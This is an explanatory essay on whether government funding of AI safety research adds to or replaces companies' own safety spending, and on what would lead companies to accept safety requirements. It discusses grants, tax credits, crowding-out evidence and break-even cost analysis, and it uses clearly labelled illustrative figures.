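# Public funding of AI safety research: can it win companies' cooperation, and does it distort competition?

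## What is public funding of AI safety research, and why is it proposed?

Public funding of AI safety research is government support for research meant to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. It includes testing a model for dangerous abilities before its release, studying what happens inside it when it answers, and training it to stay within its instructions. Capability research aims to make systems that can do more. The two overlap, since a model that follows instructions reliably is both safer and easier to sell.

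Private companies do most of the work on advanced AI and decide for themselves how much effort to put into safety. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), investment in capabilities continues to outpace safety work, and safety research can keep up only if both governments and companies put in more money. American proposals indicate the sums involved. The New Lines Institute (2026), a Washington think tank, wants the federal government to coordinate $1.5 billion of investment over five years in systems that combine machine learning with explicit logical rules, because it considers machine learning alone too unreliable for the most sensitive uses. RAND, a much larger research organisation, has examined a $10 billion programme.

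The debate centres on *frontier developers*, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. A *subsidy* is any public support that lowers a recipient's costs, including free computing as well as cash. *Conditional funding* is public money that a recipient gets only by accepting stated duties. A *safety requirement* is a duty such as outside testing, incident reporting or reaching a minimum safety level before release. Subsidies need not carry safety requirements, which a government can also impose by law without providing any funding.

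### Who gets the money, and in what form

Public funding for AI safety research has traditionally gone to universities and independent institutes. In one small current example, Bulgaria's Ministry of Education and Science supports the research institute INSAIT, and part of that support went into *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), a study of companies' own reasons to spend on safety. Academics usually publish what they find and have no product to protect, but they tend to lack the computing power and access to unreleased models that a company's own staff have.

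A government can instead employ the researchers itself. In the United States, a small division of the Commerce Department, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), assesses the safety of new AI models. Its recent history shows that such a body is exposed to politics. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the nominally independent centre had begun reporting informally to a White House office, at the request of that office or another. The same Associated Press story, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), says the division has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. The halt in publication matters most for the economics below, because developers cannot use findings they never see. By contrast, staff from Britain's AI Security Institute served in the secretariat of the *International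 AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts and which anyone may reuse under an open licence.

Public funding is controversial when it goes to AI companies. There are few clear examples of a government subsidising a frontier developer's safety research as such, but governments do buy developers' products. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported that the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures while large technology firms pitched ideas to keep getting federal contracts. A contract at the market price is not a subsidy, since the government receives a product for its money, but it gives a company that wants to keep it a reason to listen to the government.

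Public support comes in four main forms: grants, tax credits, computing and guaranteed purchases. They differ in who chooses the project and who bears the loss if it fails. With a grant, such as the Bulgarian one, the funder chooses among proposals and usually pays before anyone knows the result, so taxpayers bear the loss. With a tax credit, the company chooses the project and deducts part of its research spending from its tax bill. Officials see the project only afterwards, if at all. The United States has long had a general research credit, which is open to any qualifying research, including safety work.

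A tax credit for AI safety alone would be hard to design because it would need a definition of safety that a tax inspector could apply. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues*, a study of the US National Science Foundation's spending on trustworthy AI, notes that terms like "safe AI" and "trustworthy AI" have no precise definition, although federal strategy documents rely on them heavily. A loose definition encourages *relabelling*, in which a company reports ordinary product work as safety research to collect the support. Companies can abuse grants in the same way, but someone reads a grant proposal before the money is awarded.

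Governments can support research in kind by providing computing power. Since 2024 the National Science Foundation has run a pilot, the National AI Research Resource, that gives researchers free time on powerful machines. In the same year RAND's *Examining the landscape of tools for trustworthy AI* recommended that Britain and the United States jointly provide data and computing power for developing tools for trustworthy AI. Machine time may be worth more to a university group than its price in cash, because the group can't run experiments on large models without it. For a frontier developer, it would be one more input among many, and the developer could just as easily use it to train its next product.

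Under a guaranteed purchase, the government promises to buy something that does not yet exist, at an agreed price, if someone makes a version that meets a specification. If no one does, the taxpayer pays nothing. Governments made such promises to vaccine makers during the Covid-19 pandemic. AI safety has no well-known equivalent, and the closest thing is the ordinary federal contracts that Tucker describes. One difficulty is writing the specification. Vaccine trials can measure success by counting infections, but a buyer of a tool for detecting deception in AI models would first have to decide how to tell whether the tool works.

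### A safety technique that rivals copy free

The economic argument for this support rests on two ideas, externality and spillover. An *externality* is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than those who cause it. A *spillover* is the benefit that others, including rivals, get from research they did not pay for.

Suppose a developer invents a training method that makes its models much less likely to help a criminal. Constitutional AI, which the developer Anthropic published in 2022, is a rough example. The model criticises and rewrites its own answers using a written list of principles, and any competitor can read how the method works. The figures that follow are illustrative inventions and do not describe Constitutional AI or any company.

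Suppose a safety project costs an AI developer $40 million. It saves the developer $15 million by preventing accidents that would have hurt its own business, and it would bring in $40 million of profit from cautious customers if no other company had anything similar. The project would then earn a net $15 million, so the developer would go ahead. But if rivals can copy the method within a few months, the developer no longer stands out, and its profit from cautious customers falls to $5 million. It has then spent $40 million to gain $20 million. A manager who foresees this will drop the project, or do it and keep the details secret.

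The method would have spared outsiders $100 million of harm from the developer's own models and another $200 million from the models of rivals who copied it. The developer's accounts include none of this $300 million benefit. The harm to outsiders is the externality, and the free help to rivals is the spillover. Together they lead the developer not to fund the project, even though it would cost only $40 million.

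A grant of a little over $20 million would cover the developer's loss on the method. Alternatively, a law could make the developer pay for the whole $100 million of harm that its own models do to outsiders, and it would then fund the method itself even if competitors copied it. So an externality does not by itself show that a subsidy is the right answer. Liability makes whoever creates the risk pay for it, but it requires a victim who can prove what caused an injury, usually after the event. A subsidy works in advance, but taxpayers pay for it and officials have to pick worthwhile projects. The case for a subsidy is clearest for the spillover, because no liability rule pays an inventor for the benefits that come from competitors using its published method.

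Ordinary software has already caused externalities on this scale. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a RAND paper on AI risk and national competition, uses the incident as a model of how one firm's error spreads through its customers to everyone connected with them. It puts the cost at more than $5 billion for American firms and about $13 billion worldwide.

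Jackson adds another reason for underinvestment, drawn from studies of infrastructure after the attacks of September 2001. When firms' systems are connected, a firm that protects itself may still be harmed through one that did not, so it may decide that protection is not worth buying. This weakest-link problem can keep every firm from investing, even when all of them would gain by acting together. It affects companies that use AI more than those that build it, but developers face a version of it too, because a disaster caused by one of them could bring public anger and new restrictions on the rest.

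Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, concludes that the gap between AI risks and the science of checking AI systems will not close without outside help. ARI says philanthropists have tried to fill it, but their money and reach are limited. It cites the precedent of the National Institutes of Health, the US agency for medical research, whose grants raised the number of biotechnology patents without displacing private investment. The comparison is encouraging but a little too simple. Drug companies build on publicly funded biology because they can sell the patented drugs that result, whereas there is no such buyer for a finding that a model should be slower or be released three months later.

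### What the market already rewards

Companies do a good deal of safety research, though the argument so far implies that it will be too little. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025. These documents set out how a company plans to manage risks as its models improve. Most such efforts were voluntary.

One reason to support AI safety research is that customers want systems they can trust. A bank, for example, will not hand its accounts to a system that invents figures. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) disputes the view that testing holds American companies back, arguing that rushing untrustworthy models to market scares away individual and institutional buyers. It still gives governments responsibility for ensuring that companies have the right financial incentives, rather than leaving this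 to the market.

Jackson extends the commercial argument by describing AI competition as partly a sprint to build the best system and partly a marathon in which what counts is the gain from AI minus the cost of accidents and misuse. In one hypothetical scenario, a runner-up that starts later but has AI-related costs 5 percent lower than the winner's eventually overtakes it. The figures are invented to illustrate the mechanism, and they assume that costs stay constant and that the late starter survives long enough to catch up. But the mechanism is realistic, since a company that avoids expensive accidents keeps the money it would have lost to them.

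Insurers and courts may also push developers to be careful. Lower premiums for careful clients reward caution, and developers that expect to pay damages for harm have a reason to prevent it. Jackson is guarded about both, because insurers may struggle to price standard coverage for AI risks with little precedent, as they did for terrorism after 2001.

Liability also has a limit, because a company can lose only what it has. *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design*, a blog post, illustrates this with a hypothetical company worth $800 billion and a hypothetical disaster that does $5 trillion of damage. The company would bear at most 16 percent of the harm, and about half that if, as the post supposes, much of its value is goodwill that would vanish before the victims could collect it. That potential loss is still a large incentive to prevent a disaster, but it is far smaller than the damage, and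 it would be no larger if the disaster were ten times worse.

Companies therefore have strong commercial reasons to prevent faults that customers notice and lawyers can trace, such as a chatbot's errors in a contract, but weak ones to prevent rare disasters or harm to people who never bought anything. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), treats the fit between commercial incentives and the public interest in reliable, controllable AI as an open question that depends on how companies earn their money. A government that accepted that incentives are uneven in this way would spend little on making products dependable, which companies already have good reason to do, and would direct its money to the dangers they have little commercial reason to address.

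### Buying knowledge and buying acceptance

Proposals for public funding often conflate two aims. A government may want more safety knowledge, such as better tests, better explanations of what a model is doing, and better ways to control it. Or it may want companies to accept safety requirements they would otherwise refuse. It can achieve either aim without the other.

Public funding for AI safety can produce new knowledge or get companies to accept safety obligations, and it can do one without the other. A university team might use a grant to discover a reliable test for deception that every frontier developer then ignores. A developer might agree to let outside inspectors examine each new model in exchange for a large computing subsidy, but the inspectors might use ten-year-old methods and add nothing to the science. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to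 the Frontier's Future*, published in September 2026, is almost entirely about getting companies to accept obligations. Nguyen, its author and a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, calls the companies' voluntary commitments a start but holds that real safety will take enforceable standards and independent oversight. More research grants would not provide either one.

The two aims also require different amounts of money. Funding research means paying for researchers and their computers. A requirement may delay a company by months while its rivals continue, and the company will weigh that loss against whatever the government offers. Bengio and colleagues report that AI developers have announced data centre investments of hundreds of billions of dollars. A sum that would transform university research on AI safety could be too small to influence such companies.

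Each aim also needs its own measure of success. Funding meant to produce knowledge succeeds if it leads to *additional research*, work that would not have happened without the money. Funding meant to win acceptance succeeds if a company does something about safety that it would not have done anyway. A scheme may achieve one aim without the other, but when a minister announces a single figure for "AI safety", people can assume that it achieved both.

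Either kind of payment may disturb competition. If the government supports one developer's safety research, that developer can move its own money from safety to capabilities and gain on unsupported rivals. Even a scheme open to everyone may favour the largest companies, which already have auditors and staff to write applications, and conditions that a large company meets easily may shut out a small one. The same worry appears in a 2006 list, reproduced by Jackson, of ways to make private firms protect infrastructure against terrorism. The list includes research subsidies and tax benefits alongside regulation and publicly funded insurance, with the proviso that the policy leave "a level playing field for competing firms". But competition without subsidies is hardly neutral either if careless developers, unlike careful ones, pass their costs on to the public.

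### Would $10 billion be worth it?

A government that accepts the case for funding still has to decide how much to spend. The usual method is to multiply the probability of each harm by its size, estimate how much a programme would reduce that expected harm, and compare the reduction with the programme's cost. But nobody can agree on the probabilities for advanced AI. RAND's 2026 study of a $10 billion national programme therefore uses break-even analysis, which starts with the cost and calculates how much benefit the programme would have to produce to repay it.

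Society Speaks' *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering* (2026), a page on a public discussion site, briefly describes the study. The study examines whether a major national investment in research and development on the trustworthiness of AI could be justified across various plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs. Such an exercise produces a threshold for each set of assumptions, and the reader then judges whether the programme could reach it.

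The method needs only one line of algebra. Call the cost of the programme *C*, the loss that the country would suffer from AI without it *L*, and the share of that loss that the research prevents *r*. The programme repays its cost when *r* × *L* is at least *C*, so the break-even share is *C* divided by *L*. Some invented losses, which are not RAND's, show how it behaves when *C* is $10 billion:

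| Loss from AI without the programme (invented) | Share the research must prevent |
|---|---|
| $20 billion | 50 percent |
| $100 billion | 10 percent |
| $500 billion | 2 percent |

The programme looks like a poor investment at the top of the table, where it must halve the problem it addresses to break even, which few research programmes do, but at the bottom it need only reduce the problem by a fiftieth. The CrowdStrike failure cost American firms about $5 billion, so $10 billion of research would pay for itself by preventing two incidents of that size. This calculation does not discount benefits that arrive years after the spending, which would raise the threshold somewhat.

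These losses are all financial, and the thresholds fall sharply if the calculation includes a chance of mass death. The economist Charles Jones shows this by a different method in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* He starts from the value of about $10 million that American policymakers place on a life. On that basis, a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent risk of death, which is more than a year's national income per head. If the danger is spread over two decades, that is about 5 percent of GDP a year, depending on how well the spending works. In most scenarios in Jones's fuller model, spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justified even when future generations are given no weight. For the United States that is roughly $300 billion a year, about thirty times RAND's whole programme.

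Jones told Stanford GSB (2026), his business school's magazine, that he found the numbers shockingly large, and that a 1 percent probability of disaster is enough to support them. At the same valuation of $10 million per life, for some 340 million Americans, the $10 billion programme would repay its cost if it lowered the chance of everyone's death by about three in a million.

A threshold this low ought to cause some suspicion, because almost any project with "safety" in its title could claim to meet it and nobody could show otherwise. When the stakes are this high, the argument depends on whether the research reduces the danger at all, rather than on the size of the danger. Break-even analysis only calculates how effective the research must be to justify its cost, so a threshold of 2 percent, or of three in a million, is no evidence that the programme would reach it.

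A programme that clears the threshold may still not be the best use of the money. The same $10 billion might prevent more harm if it paid for inspectors, or a liability law might prevent more at a fraction of the public cost. The calculation also counts everything the programme's researchers discover as a benefit of the programme, although some of them would have made the same discoveries on a company's payroll. If half the money replaces private spending, the other half has to prevent twice as much harm per dollar for taxpayers to break even.

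## Does public money add to companies' safety research or replace it?

Suppose a company spends $100 million a year on safety research and a government gives it another $10 million for the same purpose. If the company's total rises to $110 million, all the public money has gone into additional research. If the total stays at $100 million, the company has moved $10 million of its own money elsewhere. Economists call this replacement of private spending *crowding out*. Most real cases fall between these two. The total can also rise by more than the grant, because a company that sees that an idea works may add money of its own.

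A company's accounts do not show whether a grant added to its safety research or replaced it, because they do not record what the company would have spent without the grant. Comparing its spending with the year before is misleading when spending is growing quickly anyway, as it is at AI companies. It is also misleading to compare the company with those that got no grant, because officials try to pick the strongest applicants, who would probably have done more research in any case. The best studies therefore compare companies where a rule or ranking determined, almost by chance, which ones got grants. Those studies come from other industries, so for AI safety the reasoning has to begin with theory.

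### When free research replaces a company's own

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Nikita Tsoy models one supplier of a language model and several competing firms that build products on it, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. Such accidents cost the agencies money. The supplier can make them rarer through general safety training, which helps every agency. Each agency can also do further training on its own data, which helps only itself.

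Call the supplier's safety work *n* and the firm's own work *k*, both measured in units of training data. The supplier's data fit the firm's tasks less well than the firm's own data do, so *n* units count for only *n*^ρ, where ρ is a number between 0 and 1. The firm cares about the sum of the two. Each further unit prevents fewer accidents than the one before, and the firm stops when the next unit would cost more than it saves. If *k*ₘ is the total at which that happens, the firm's own investment is

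*k* = max(0, *k*ₘ − *n*^ρ).

The firm tops up whatever the supplier provides until the total reaches *k*ₘ, and does nothing if the supplier has already reached it. The table uses invented values, with *k*ₘ at 100 and ρ at 0.5, so the supplier's work counts as its square root.

| Supplier's work, *n* | What it counts for | Firm's own work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| 2,500 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
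| 10,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 14,400 | 120 | 0 | 120 |

From the first row to the second, the supplier does more than six times as much work, the firm cuts its own effort from 80 to 50, and the product is no safer. More work by the supplier improves safety only once the firm has stopped doing any itself.

Tsoy does not model public research, but the model can be extended to cover it by treating *n* as research that a government pays for and gives away. In that extension, the company fully offsets any increase in public research by cutting its own safety work, until it does none.

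A subsidy that makes the company's own safety work cheaper has a different effect, because it raises the total at which the company stops. Tsoy's formula for that total is

*k*ₘ = (β*bA*/λ)^(1/(1+β)).

Here λ is the price of a unit of safety work, *b* measures how much a lack of safety data adds to the firm's costs, *A* is how strongly its profit depends on its costs, and β is how fast accidents fall as the data grow. If the government pays a quarter of that price, λ falls by 25 percent. When β is 1, *k*ₘ then rises from 100 to about 115. If the supplier still does 400 units, the firm's own work rises from 80 units to about 95.

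Even this involves some crowding out. Suppose a unit costs $1 million, so the firm spent $80 million before the subsidy. With the subsidy, it does a little over $95 million of work. The government pays about $24 million of that and the firm pays about $72 million. The firm's spending therefore falls by about $8 million, and each public dollar adds roughly 65 cents of research.

Tsoy reaches a similar conclusion about whom to subsidize. Subsidizing firms raises total investment if they still invest for themselves. Once they have stopped, the subsidy has to go to the supplier, which tends to invest too little because the fees it negotiates are less than the full benefit to the firms.

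The complete crowding out in the table depends on assuming that the supplier's work does the same job as the firm's, but public research often does a different job. If a university team found a cheaper way to test models, for example, λ would fall for everyone, and companies would do more safety work.

Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risk and deals with everyday errors that cost the firms money, such as offensive output or unqualified advice. If a disaster would mostly harm outsiders, a company might choose to do almost nothing to prevent it, so public money would have little research to crowd out. This goes beyond the model, but it suggests that a grant could be wasteful if it pays for making chatbots reliable, yet mostly add to companies' own research if it pays for work on rare disasters.

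### How companies responded to subsidies elsewhere

The most encouraging evidence on tax relief comes from Britain. In 2008 it doubled the size limits below which a company counted as small for research tax relief, raising the asset limit from €43 million to €86 million. Small companies could deduct an extra 75 percent of their research costs from taxable profit, compared with an extra 30 percent for large ones. Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues (2022), in *Do Tax Incentives for Research Increase Firm Innovation?*, used tax returns and patent records to compare companies just under the new limit with companies just over it. The two groups had looked similar before the reform, so a later difference probably came from the tax relief.

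The companies under the limit filed about 76 percent more patents, an effect that lasted up to seven years. Other companies working on similar technology also patented more, which is direct evidence of a spillover. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues calculate that the whole scheme produced about $2 of private research for every $1 of taxpayers' money between 2006 and 2011. The rise in patents is reassuring because a company cannot obtain a patent by renaming its expenses. But the response was strongest among companies that were likely to have trouble raising money, and leading AI developers do not fit that description.

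Grants to small energy companies show the same pattern. The US Department of Energy ranks applications to its small-business research programme and funds those above a line. A Department of Energy (2019) report analyses the rankings from 1995 to 2013. *Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) used ranked applicants to estimate the grants' effects. An early-stage grant raised a company's patenting and revenue, and roughly doubled its chance of later attracting venture capital, from 10 to 19 percent according to *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014). Private investors were therefore adding to the public money. Howell doubts that they were just treating the award as a mark of quality, which suggests that the money itself mattered.

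The programme's larger follow-up grants did much less. According to a summary of the research in NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, their only measurable effect was a small rise in patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. Almost 40 percent of the companies that won an early grant never applied for the larger one, and the summary reports signs that those with the best prospects were the most likely not to apply.

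The study most relevant to AI, *How effective are R&D tax incentives?* (Appelt, Bajgar and colleagues, 2025), is less encouraging. It combined R&D surveys with tax records from 19 rich countries for 2000 to 2021. Each dollar of tax relief was associated with about 60 cents of additional research on average. Among small and medium-sized companies that did relatively little research, a 1 percent fall in the after-tax cost of research raised research spending by more than 1.5 percent. Large companies with research at the core of their business showed essentially no response.

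Appelt and colleagues found that large companies reacted more slowly than small ones, and still responded less in the long run. Part of the explanation seems to be access to loans. Tax relief had its strongest effect on young companies, and small companies responded most in their spending on wages and materials, which a lender cannot seize and sell as it can a building. Frontier developers can raise billions of dollars from investors, so on this evidence a general research tax credit would mostly pay them for research they were going to do anyway.

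Large companies would collect much of the money from a research tax credit. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Research and Development (R&D) Tax Credit* (2026), corporations with revenue of at least $250 million made 14 percent of US claims for the credit in 2013 but received 85 percent of the money.

Military research gives some reason to think that public money can attract private money on a larger scale. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) used changes in defence research budgets to estimate this effect, because those budgets depend more on wars and international tension than on an industry's commercial prospects. Across industries in rich countries, a 10 percent rise in government-funded research led to about 4 percent more privately funded research. But defence companies have a reason to add their own money, because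 if their research succeeds they can hope to sell the resulting weapon to the same government. Safety findings have no such buyer unless the government decides to pay for them.

Evidence on the Pentagon's grants to small businesses is weaker. *Nurturing America's Seed Fund*, an article in *Issues in Science and Technology*, draws on recent National Academies reviews of five agencies' programmes, including the Pentagon's, and concludes that they work, though differently in each agency. People who took part in those reviews wrote the article, and a programme review is weaker evidence than a comparison of companies that narrowly won grants with companies that narrowly lost.

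All these studies are about money paid to companies. Governments can instead fund research outside companies and let companies build on it, as the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) does. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2015), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, relied on the agency's rigid peer-review rules, which gave some research areas more money than others for reasons unrelated to their promise. An extra $10 million of NIH funding led to 2.3 more private-sector patents.

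This gives some support to the NIH precedent that Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Preventing the Next Hugging Face Hack* cites in urging Congress to pass the Reliable AI Research Act. Companies evidently did more with the new knowledge than they would have without it. But the study counts patents rather than research budgets, so it cannot rule out that companies also dropped some work that the NIH was now doing for them.

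### A tax credit for AI safety

The best-developed proposals for AI would pay the companies. In March 2025 ARI began urging Republicans in Congress to add a tax credit for AI safety to that year's budget bill, according to Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025). The law Congress passed in July restored the immediate deduction of research costs in general but did not include the credit.

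Americans for Responsible Innovation's memo *AI Security Tax Incentive* proposes a 25 percent tax credit for ten years. To claim it, a developer would have to spend more on qualifying research than in the previous year, publish its findings (with sensitive details removed) and maintain a public policy on how it manages the risks of more capable models. Eight kinds of research would qualify, including alignment (making AI systems act in line with human values) but also data privacy, fairness and "human-AI collaboration".

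ARI's worked example leaves the size of the benefit unclear. In *AI Security Tax Incentives*, Haykel imagines a developer with $1 billion of income and $40 million of qualifying research, and describes a quarter of the research cost, $10 million, as income exempt from tax. At a 21 percent corporate tax rate, that exemption would save the company only $2.1 million, about 5 percent of the research cost. An ordinary credit would reduce its tax bill by the full $10 million, or 25 percent of the cost. The memo elsewhere describes an ordinary credit, and the calculations below assume one.

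In *Racing to Safety*, a 2026 law review article, law professors Mirit Eyal-Cohen and Yonathan Arbel propose a broader plan. They estimate that AI companies spend tens or even hundreds of dollars on capabilities for every dollar they spend on safety. Their plan combines a tax credit for safety research with tax breaks for customers who buy secure AI products, and it would take tax benefits back from unsafe developers to pay for public safety work. Their central argument is that a tax incentive can make safety research profitable without making capability research unprofitable, so a government that fears falling behind China could still adopt it.

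Narotzki, a tax scholar who reviewed an earlier draft of the article, says the credit would cover alignment research, tests of resistance to attack, tools that explain a model's decisions, and staff training in secure design. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel would start with broad categories that an auditor can verify and refine them as the field matures.

How much research such a credit adds per public dollar depends heavily on which spending qualifies. Suppose a hypothetical developer spent $400 million on safety last year, would spend $420 million this year without a credit, and spends $440 million with one. The credit adds $20 million of research in both columns of the table, but taxpayers pay very different amounts for it.

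| | 25 percent credit on all spending | 25 percent credit on the increase over last year |
|---|---|---|
| Spending that earns the credit | $440 million | $40 million |
| Credit the company receives | $110 million | $10 million |
| Extra research | $20 million | $20 million |
| Public cost per dollar of extra research | $5.50 | $0.50 |

ARI requires an increase in safety spending over the previous year, but this does little to encourage new spending when safety budgets are rising across the industry. Haykel writes that the requirement makes the credit an incentive for new investment instead of a subsidy for existing work, but in Haykel's example the credit applies to the whole $40 million, not just the increase. Under that rule, the developer in the table would collect $105 million on the $420 million it was going to spend anyway.

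When a company's research budget is falling, the rule can make a large sum depend on a small difference in spending. A company that spent $400 million last year and plans to spend $390 million this year gets nothing. If it can find another $11 million of qualifying spending, it gets about $100 million. This gives it a very strong incentive either to do more research or to look for $11 million of other expenses that could pass as research.

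A credit on increases alone is far cheaper, but it is also a weaker incentive than the second column of the table implies. The extra $20 million earns the company $5 million this year. It also raises next year's base by $20 million, so the company loses $5 million of credit then if its spending is still growing. The company gains only the use of $5 million for a year, worth about $250,000 at 5 percent interest. A finance department that looked one year ahead would be unlikely to approve $20 million of research for that.

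Since 1981, the United States has tried to use a tax credit to reward only increases in companies' research, but the Congressional Research Service concludes that the credit is no better at targeting extra research than a flat credit on all research would be. The more popular version pays 14 percent on spending above half of the company's average over the past three years. Because a dollar spent today raises that average in each of the next three years, the real incentive is about 8 percent. Another version pays 20 percent on spending above a base that must equal at least half of the current year's research. Nearly all companies are at that minimum, so an extra dollar of research also raises the base by 50 cents and earns only 10 cents.

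A safety credit could avoid the problem for a while by using a base that the company can't change, such as its spending in one past year. But if a developer's safety budget doubled every year along with the rest of its business, three-quarters of it would be above the base after two years, and the government would again be paying mostly for growth that would have happened anyway. Officials would also need a reliable figure for the base year, and companies have not had to report safety spending separately in their accounts.

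### Are rich companies short of money or of a reason?

Most of the evidence for research subsidies comes from companies that needed cash, and frontier developers do not. Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, accepts that they are rich but argues that a credit could still be useful, because their problem is how they allocate resources rather than how they finance research. OpenAI, for example, promised a safety team a fifth of its computing power and, by Arbel's account, gave it only 1 or 2 percent. In Arbel's view, the credit would influence a research director deciding where to assign the next team of engineers or group of chips.

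Arbel's main precedent is the Orphan Drug Act, a 1983 US law that encourages companies to develop drugs for rare diseases. Pharmaceutical companies already had plenty of money but saw little profit in treating so few patients. The law originally gave them a tax credit for half the cost of clinical trials, and Congress cut the credit to a quarter of the cost in 2017. Hundreds of drugs for rare diseases have won approval since the law passed.

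The number of approvals does not show how many resulted from the law, because drug research was advancing anyway. Yin (2008) provides better evidence in *Market Incentives and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, which examined new clinical trials. The law lastingly increased new trials for the more common of the rare diseases, but had only a limited effect for the rarest. Yin concluded that a tax credit can stimulate private research, but that the size of the effect depends on how much revenue the market offers.

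This supports Arbel's claim that a targeted credit can change what a rich company works on. But the orphan drug credit went to projects that could already earn something, because patients and insurers pay for the drugs and the law gives their makers seven years of exclusive sales. AI safety research lacks comparable buyers and legal protection, and much of it would earn nothing even if a credit halved its cost.

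Arbel's distinction is compatible with the near-zero response that Appelt and colleagues found among large, research-intensive companies, because they measured total research budgets. A general research credit makes every project cheaper in the same proportion, so it gives a research director no reason to prefer one project to another. A credit for safety alone would give a reason to prefer safety projects. A company could respond by moving money from capabilities to safety without changing its total research budget, and a study of total budgets would not detect the change. However, no comparable study confirms Arbel's distinction.

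The harder problem for Arbel is that the incentive may be small next to the profits from AI. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a group of chips costs $100 million a year to run and would be worth $300 million to the company if used to train the next product. Lending the chips to the safety team costs the company $300 million in lost business, and a 25 percent credit on the running cost returns $25 million. The credit therefore lowers the real price of safety work by about 8 percent, not 25. In Tsoy's formula, with β still at 1, that would raise the total from 100 to about 104 instead of 115. Such a credit would change decisions that were already close, and fewer decisions would be close if chips were scarce.

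ARI's publication rule weakens the incentive further. A finding that rivals can read does more for safety than one that stays secret, but a developer that publishes gives up any advantage the finding would have brought. In the previous section's invented example, a $40 million project left the developer $20 million short once competitors could copy it. A 25 percent credit would cover only half of that loss.

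Arbel recognises the difficulty and suggests other rewards for companies that share their methods. They could get priority for federal contracts, or a patent that they must license to everyone at a modest royalty. Such a patent is closer to what the Orphan Drug Act offered, because the inventor can earn royalties from rivals who use the method.

Even if a tax credit leads a company to do more safety research, the total amount of safety research may not grow. If a developer uses its credit to hire five specialists from a university's safety group, its research grows while the university's shrinks. The company would still meet every condition for additional research in the tax rules. The gain to society would depend on whether the five got more done with the company's computers and unreleased models than they had at the university, and on whether anyone trained their replacements.

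### Telling safety work from capability work

A credit also fails to add research if companies only relabel what they already do. The best measurement of this relabelling comes from China, where companies pay a much lower tax rate if they spend a set share of their revenue on research. Before 2008 the share was 5 percent, and a domestic company that reached it and met the scheme's other conditions cut its tax rate from 33 to 15 percent. The government later set the share at 3, 4 or 6 percent, depending on the company's size.

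Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, found that many companies reported research spending just above the threshold for a tax cut. In 2011 the scheme raised large companies' reported research spending by 25 percent. But Chinese accounts include research in administrative expenses, and other administrative expenses dropped sharply at the same threshold. Companies had apparently relabelled ordinary costs as research. Chen and colleagues estimate that relabelling made up 24.2 percent of reported research spending. The rest was real and raised productivity.

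The relabelling was detectable because it left a gap in a neighbouring account. At an AI company, safety and capability work may share a research budget and involve the same people, so a change of label would leave no such gap. The safety label might even be honest, since training a model on human feedback can both reduce dangerous answers and make the product more pleasant to use. Under ARI's eight headings, a team that improves how a chatbot works with office staff could plausibly claim to be doing research on human-AI collaboration.

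Arbel acknowledges that measuring results does not solve this problem. Scores on many safety tests rise with a model's general ability, so a developer can appear to make progress on safety just by building a more capable model. But Arbel argues that companies already have every reason to invest in capabilities, and that it would be irrational for them to risk their reputation with elaborate schemes to divert a modest safety subsidy.

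The reply addresses the worry that a safety credit would finance extra capability research, but not the worry that the public would get nothing for its money. If a company simply reclassifies $100 million of existing product work as safety research, a 25 percent credit gives it $25 million without changing its safety or capability work. The risk to its reputation is small when outsiders can reasonably disagree about what counts as safety research.

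Auditing can help. In the Chinese study's simulations, an ordinary tax credit does more for research when companies have little reason to relabel. When relabelling is common, a threshold can work better, because fewer companies qualify and the authorities can examine each one more closely. Frontier developers are so few that officials could inspect every claim under either system. But they would have to understand the research, and Narotzki warns that tax authorities may lack the expertise. ARI would let them consult the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency.

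A narrower definition would make their job easier. A credit limited to a few activities with little commercial use, such as tests of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, would leave less room for relabelling. It would also be more likely to pay for work that companies would not otherwise do. But officials would have to choose the activities in advance, and they might leave out the approach that turned out to matter most. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel prefer to start with a broad definition because waiting until someone can measure safety precisely would favour capability work in the meantime.

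Having so few developers makes inspection easier, but it also makes it harder to learn whether a credit worked. The British and American studies had enough companies on either side of a cutoff to compare averages. Nobody could do that with about a dozen frontier developers, each of them unusual. The government could collect spending figures before the credit began, but a developer that expected a reward for later increases would have a reason to keep its first figure low. A grant competition for universities and small companies would at least produce a ranking of applicants, and researchers could follow those who narrowly missed out to see what happens without the money.

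## What would persuade a company to accept safety requirements in return for money?

To get a company to accept a safety requirement, a government has to change a business decision, and the price depends on four quantities. Let *c* be the cost of complying, such as auditors, staff and computing for tests. Let *b* be the private benefit of safety, from accidents avoided and customers won, and *g* the ground lost, meaning profit that passes to rivals who do not comply. Let *s* be the payment. A company that looks only at its profits accepts when

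*b* + *s* ≥ *c* + *g*.

A government can also charge a penalty *t* for refusing. The company then accepts when *s* + *t* is at least *c* + *g* − *b*, so adding a dollar to the penalty has the same effect on its decision as adding a dollar to the payment.

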